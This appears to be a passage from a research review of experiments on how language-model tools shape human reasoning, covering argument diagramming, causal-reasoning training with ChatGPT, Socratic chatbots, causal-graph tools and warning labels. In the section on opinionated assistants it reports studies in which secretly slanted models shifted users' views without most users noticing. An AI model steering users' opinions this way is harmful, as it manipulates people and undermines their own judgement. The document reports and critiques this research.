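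*KITA AI* (2026), a system for policy deliberation, lists the people a policy affects, runs a debate that makes the disagreements explicit, and reports the possible outcomes of each position under several value systems. It therefore does not need to choose a winner on such questions. For example, it could report the minimum wage as a success if the aim is to have fewer poor households, but a failure if the aim is to avoid making any household newly poor.

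## Experiments with people who use these tools

A policy analyst who gets a causal graph from a language model might use it to find a weak assumption in an argument, or might accept it without question. If the graph is right, the analyst reaches the same answer either way. An experiment can therefore show that a tool improves reasoning only if it measures more than the answer or includes cases where the tool is wrong.

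### Learning to draw arguments

Teachers used argument diagrams long before language models existed. *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) studied a 12-week seminar at Princeton University in which first-year students turned passages of philosophy into tree diagrams. Green brackets marked reasons, red brackets marked objections, and dashed borders marked unstated claims that the argument needed. The students spent about five and a half hours a week on exercises and revised their diagrams after feedback. Instructors rarely explained the readings, so the students had to work out each argument themselves.

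Between 2013 and 2017, 105 seminar students and 56 other first-years answered logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, at the start and end of a semester. The seminar students got 2.6 more questions right the second time, while the others got 0.5 more. This gap of 2.1 questions is an effect size of 0.71 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual results vary). The seminar students had started 1.5 questions behind, and low scorers tended to improve more. Adjusting for this reduces the gap to 1.5 questions.

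A grader who did not know the writers' identities also scored 15 essays from the seminar and 44 from a lecture course on the same topics. The seminar essays scored 0.87 standard deviations higher, and the gap was widest in how well students understood the arguments.

Cullen and colleagues could not assign students to the seminar at random, though their comparison group was mainly people who had wanted a place when the class was full. A larger problem is that the seminar students had months of practice and individual feedback, while the comparison group had no training in analysing arguments. Cullen and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the gain came from the diagrams. The students also drew the diagrams themselves. A language model that supplies a finished graph removes that step, so the study is better evidence for teaching analysts to draw graphs than for giving them finished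 ones.

### Causal training, with and without ChatGPT

*Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?* (Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues, 2026) compares teaching people to reason about causes with giving them a language model. The researchers, from OpenAI, Bocconi University in Italy and other institutions, ran a trial in November 2025 with 1,053 first-year students of economics, finance and management. They randomly assigned each of 13 classes to causal training, ChatGPT, both or neither.

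The training was a short game with 12 two-option questions about policies in an imaginary city. It taught students to set out a chain of causes and effects, explain the mechanism behind each link and say when the link would fail. Students without the training answered the same questions but got no explanations or feedback. Everyone then wrote up to 180 words of advice on how the university could get its alumni to notice and buy its branded merchandise. The study used the GPT-4o version of ChatGPT, which is much weaker than the leading models of late 2026.

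| Outcome | Training alone | ChatGPT alone | Extra effect of combining them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming mechanisms | +0.55 standard deviations | No clear effect | Positive |
| Falsifiable statements | +0.85 standard deviations | No clear effect | +0.20 standard deviations |
| Coherent logic | +0.15 standard deviations | +0.45 standard deviations | +0.48 standard deviations |
| Evaluators' score, from 1 to 5 | Slightly negative | +0.86 points | No clear effect |

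Students with both kinds of help kept using what they had learned, although they could have relied on ChatGPT instead. Together, the three effects on coherent logic put them about 1.1 standard deviations above students with neither. However, the trained students had just been instructed to remember the skills from the game, so the trial doesn't show whether the habit lasts. A language model also scored the causal reasoning, and its scores may have depended more on phrases such as "this works because" than on the quality of the reason.

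The effect on mechanisms, 0.55 standard deviations, was only about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale because students' scores for mechanisms varied so little. The gain for falsifiable statements was nearly nine-tenths of a point.

### Why the evaluators did not reward causal reasoning

Twenty master's students evaluated the answers without knowing which kind of help each writer had received. Three of them scored each answer with a marketing rubric. Full marks for awareness required several ways of reaching alumni, memorable products and a way to spread the word, such as alumni ambassadors. Full marks for usage required easy purchasing and reasons to buy again. The rubric gave no credit for explaining why a tactic would work or when it would fail. In a 180-word answer, a sentence saying that recent graduates can't afford luxury goods also leaves less room for another tactic.

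The scores fit this explanation. Among otherwise similar answers, evaluations were about 0.2 points lower for each extra point for mechanisms, and 0.11 to 0.16 points lower for each extra point for falsifiability. The training raised both scores by enough to lower students' evaluations by an estimated 0.1 to 0.2 points. The evaluators also gave lower scores to answers whose main idea was unlike other students' ideas, and the training made such answers more common.

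ChatGPT helped students produce more ideas and more coherent text, and the evaluators rewarded both. After Asirvatham and colleagues adjusted for these features and writing style, 0.36 points of the 0.86-point gain remained, so better presentation doesn't explain all of it. But the scores measured how well an answer met a standard, not whether the advice would have sold merchandise.

A policy office that asks for a list of measures might score its staff the same way. Someone reviewing the minimum-wage argument would want the opposite, because "this fails if employers cut hours" is the most useful sentence the analyst could write. The result also comes from only three or four classes per condition, so differences between teachers or classes could explain some of the smaller effects.

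### Questions instead of answers

A model can also ask questions and keep its own opinion out of the conversation. The registered plan for one trial of this Socratic approach, Braley's *Evaluating the impact of AI-powered reasoning in deliberative processes* (2025), called for 1,500 people to debate whether people with mental illnesses should have the right to buy firearms. Each person would first do one of five things:

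- answer a model's questions about their reasoning;
- write a paragraph in support of their view, without a model;
- discuss their emotions about the issue with a model;
- have a model correct their grammar;
- wait for two minutes.

These comparisons could separate the effect of the questions from the effects of stopping to think, calming down or using a chatbot. The plan also included offering some participants a bonus or a lottery prize for thoughtful arguments. The two main outcomes were the quality of each person's argument, on a scale from 0 to 6, and movement from an extreme position towards the middle. A second experiment would test other topics with 4,000 people.

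The registry contains no results, but a Stanford working paper, *Beyond argumentation*, appears to report them, since it used the same platform, topic and kinds of comparison. Across two experiments with 5,000 participants, the questions moved people with extreme views towards the middle, first on guns and mental illness, and then on abortion, handguns and voter identification. These people also donated more across party lines and endorsed fewer extreme comments. According to an analysis of the conversations, their views moderated because they considered other perspectives more, not because they argued better.

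Considering other perspectives could help an analyst notice a missing side effect. But moving to the middle helps only if the extreme position was wrong, and someone who is very confident that a minimum-wage increase will eliminate few jobs may be right. A month later, the results were mixed, and the effect had hardly spread to other issues. The Stanford Daily's *HAI's Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC* (2025) reports that Washington, D.C. began using the platform in city proceedings in July 2025.

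Ordinary conversations with chatbots also change people's opinions, but they don't seem to bring those opinions closer together. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Most discussed one of 12 policy topics, which covered 65 proposals in all, while a control group discussed travel. About 44 percent of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views.

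To judge whether this influence was healthy, Hewitt and colleagues compared it with deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens read balanced material, talk in small groups and question experts with competing views. On average, the chatbots tended to move opinion on each proposal in the same direction as the polls had, while the conversations about travel showed no such pattern. The polls had also narrowed the spread of opinions. After the chatbot conversations, the spread was slightly wider, though not clearly more so than in the control group. The researchers caution that similar changes of opinion can come from different processes. A participant who learned how a tax credit works would look the same in these data as one who deferred to GPT-5.

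### Small studies of tools that show their reasoning

Some researchers have built tools that let users inspect and edit a model's reasoning instead of reading one long answer. *Criticality* (Chang, Srinivasan and Palani, 2026) describes a system that splits a decision into parts such as its purpose, assumptions and consequences. The system links each claim to passages in a report and marks whether each passage supports or contradicts the claim. Thirteen people made one decision with Criticality and another with ChatGPT 5 Pro. Raters who did not know which tool the participants had used preferred the justifications written with Criticality.

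This is encouraging, because the justifications had to explain a choice. But 13 people is a small sample, and Criticality differed from ChatGPT in so many ways that the comparison can't show which feature helped. One of those features could also steer the user. Criticality switches off any assumption that the report contradicts or does too little to support, and leaves it out of later steps unless the user switches it back on. An analyst might want to keep such an assumption, since a claim that a memo contradicts elsewhere could be the memo's weakest point.

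Chang and colleagues also interviewed five professionals before building the system. Four preferred direct recommendations over questions, the fifth preferred Socratic questions, and none wanted the tool to provoke them. People may therefore avoid the help that makes them think hardest.

CausalChat is closer to the task of examining a policy argument, because its users edit a causal graph. They ask GPT-4 about a link, and charts show how plausible GPT-4 rates each direction and which confounders or intermediate steps it suggests. In *CausalChat*, Zhang, Kota and colleagues (2025) tested the tool with three experts in public health and related fields and six students with no training in epidemiology. The students had to settle nine links between factors such as health, debt and life expectancy in US counties. Each student settled three per stage, and all six went through the stages in the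 same order.

| Stage | Help available | Links settled wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A score for how well the graph fitted the data | 5 of 18 |
| 2 | GPT-4's answers as text | 7 of 18 |
| 3 | GPT-4's answers as charts, with short explanations | 1 of 18 |

The students took an average of 3.3 minutes per link with the text and 0.9 minutes with the charts, so the text seems to have overwhelmed them. They could choose which links to settle first, so they probably left the hardest ones for the charts, but they also had more practice by then.

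Students may have decided faster and more accurately because the charts helped them reason, or because the charts made GPT-4's opinion easier to copy. A student who followed GPT-4's ratings without thinking would have done well whenever GPT-4 was right, and the link between poor health and life expectancy is well known. To separate the two explanations, Zhang and colleagues would have needed some links that GPT-4 got wrong.

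The three experts liked the tool, and one felt it validated her expectation that treatment for withdrawal links opioid prescriptions to deaths. But GPT-4 may have learned this from the same literature as she did. Two of the experts worried about GPT-4's reliability, and one of them suggested a disclaimer that some links may be missing or point the wrong way.

In one of the paper's scenarios, an imaginary epidemiologist learns that more primary care doctors generally means more opioid prescriptions. She would prefer the opposite, so she asks how more doctors could lead to fewer prescriptions and gets several mechanisms, such as access to other treatments. This is a good way to look for a policy that might work, but it would be equally useful to someone who had already chosen a conclusion and needed reasons for it.

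*Guided Sensemaking* (Bhatia, Parent and Bhatia, 2026) describes a third tool, which builds "discourse graphs" that show how a writer's claims and reasons connect. In this design, one AI agent asks questions while a person writes, another draws the graph, and a third merges it with other people's graphs. The designers have not yet tested it on users.

A test should check whether the software attributes claims to users that they didn't make, as it does in an example from Bhatia and colleagues. A student writes that collaborative documents can be very confusing, especially spreadsheets with many rows and columns. The graph attributes to the student the claim that collaborative editing is confusing and supports it with "information overload", though the student mentioned neither editing nor overload. Both are reasonable guesses, but the researchers emphasise that the graph's content comes from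 its users, and a student who trusts that may end up defending a point the software added.

### Assistants with an opinion

Experiments in which researchers deliberately slanted the tool give better evidence on whether people adopt its view. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone, while the others got suggestions from GPT-3 as they typed. Hidden instructions made GPT-3 favour social media for one group and criticise it for another.

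People with a slanted assistant were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue its side in any given sentence. The assistant also affected the opinions they reported in a survey after the task. Of those with the favourable assistant, 45 percent said social media was good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who wrote alone. The effect sizes were about 0.2 in both directions. Since the two assistants pushed opinions in opposite directions, merely having an assistant can't explain the result.

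Haste explains only some of the effect on the posts. Participants wrote 63 percent of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, and those who spent four to six minutes on the task still wrote posts that leaned towards the assistant's side. Only 10 percent of participants who already agreed with the assistant, and 30 percent of those who disagreed, said its suggestions were unbalanced. Because most people didn't notice the slant, there is reason to be cautious about the Socratic trial's finding that participants felt just as much in control of their views with the model as without it.

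Jakesch and colleagues chose a strong slant, and 86 percent of the full sentences GPT-3 suggested supported the intended side. The milder leanings researchers have measured in ordinary models might have a smaller effect. The opinion survey was part of the same short session, so it can't show whether the change lasted.

A larger study followed in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that more than 2,500 people wrote about subjects such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Those with a biased assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than those without one. About three-quarters of the people with an assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

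The shift also appeared among people who accepted none of the suggestions. An analyst who has read a model's suggested causal links may therefore be influenced even by the ones they delete. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Science News that he now writes down his own thoughts before asking an AI for help. An analyst could sketch a memo's causal graph before looking at the model's version, though neither experiment tested whether this protects against the shift.

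### Whether warnings help

In the 2026 study, a disclaimer similar to "ChatGPT can make mistakes" made no difference. The Transmitter reports that telling people about the bias after they finished writing didn't reverse the shift.

A more pointed warning did help people resist a chatbot that was openly trying to persuade them. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. GPT-4.1 then argued for the economists' view for three rounds. Without a warning, participants' agreement with their original view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Among participants who had first read that ChatGPT was biased against their party, it fell by 0.86 points, 28 percent less.

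Some people's agreement might have fallen anyway when they answered the same question a second time, in which case the warning removed more than 28 percent of the actual persuasion. The study had no group without a conversation to measure this. A general note that models have biases which their makers try to correct had less effect than the partisan warnings. This is consistent with the failure of the disclaimer in the other study, since "This tool can make mistakes" doesn't tell readers which way to adjust.

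But a warning that lowers trust also makes people less likely to give up mistaken beliefs. Among people who had strongly held the rejected view, 34 percent abandoned it without a warning and 22 percent did so after the stronger of the two partisan warnings. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that people who had read that warning wrote more and argued more, but this doesn't show that they were better at telling good claims from bad ones. Similarly, distrusting every link in a causal graph equally does not help an analyst find an invented one.

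### Outcomes these studies leave out

None of these studies measured whether users notice a causal link that a model invented. The CausalChat experts came closest when they corrected a graph with one reversed link, but they knew their task was to refine the graph, and GPT-4 had not suggested the reversed link. The studies also didn't test whether users notice that a graph has left out a link or a denial.

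It is also unknown whether people remember which claims came from the author and which the model added. After reading a graph of the minimum-wage argument, someone might wrongly remember the author predicting job losses when the model had added that link. The slanted assistants wrote sentences, so those experiments can't show whether an arrow in a diagram shifts opinions as much. An arrow might shift them more easily if the diagram looks like a neutral summary.

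One experiment could cover most of this. Researchers would give everyone the same policy memo, along with an accurate graph, a graph containing an invented link, a graph missing a crucial link, or no graph. Some participants would draw their own graph first. Everyone would identify the links the author claims and the one the conclusion most depends on. They would also give their opinion of the policy before and after the exercise. People who use a graph to check the argument should do almost as well with a faulty graph as with an accurate one. Those who accept the graph without checking it would do well with an accurate one, but worse with a faulty one than with none.
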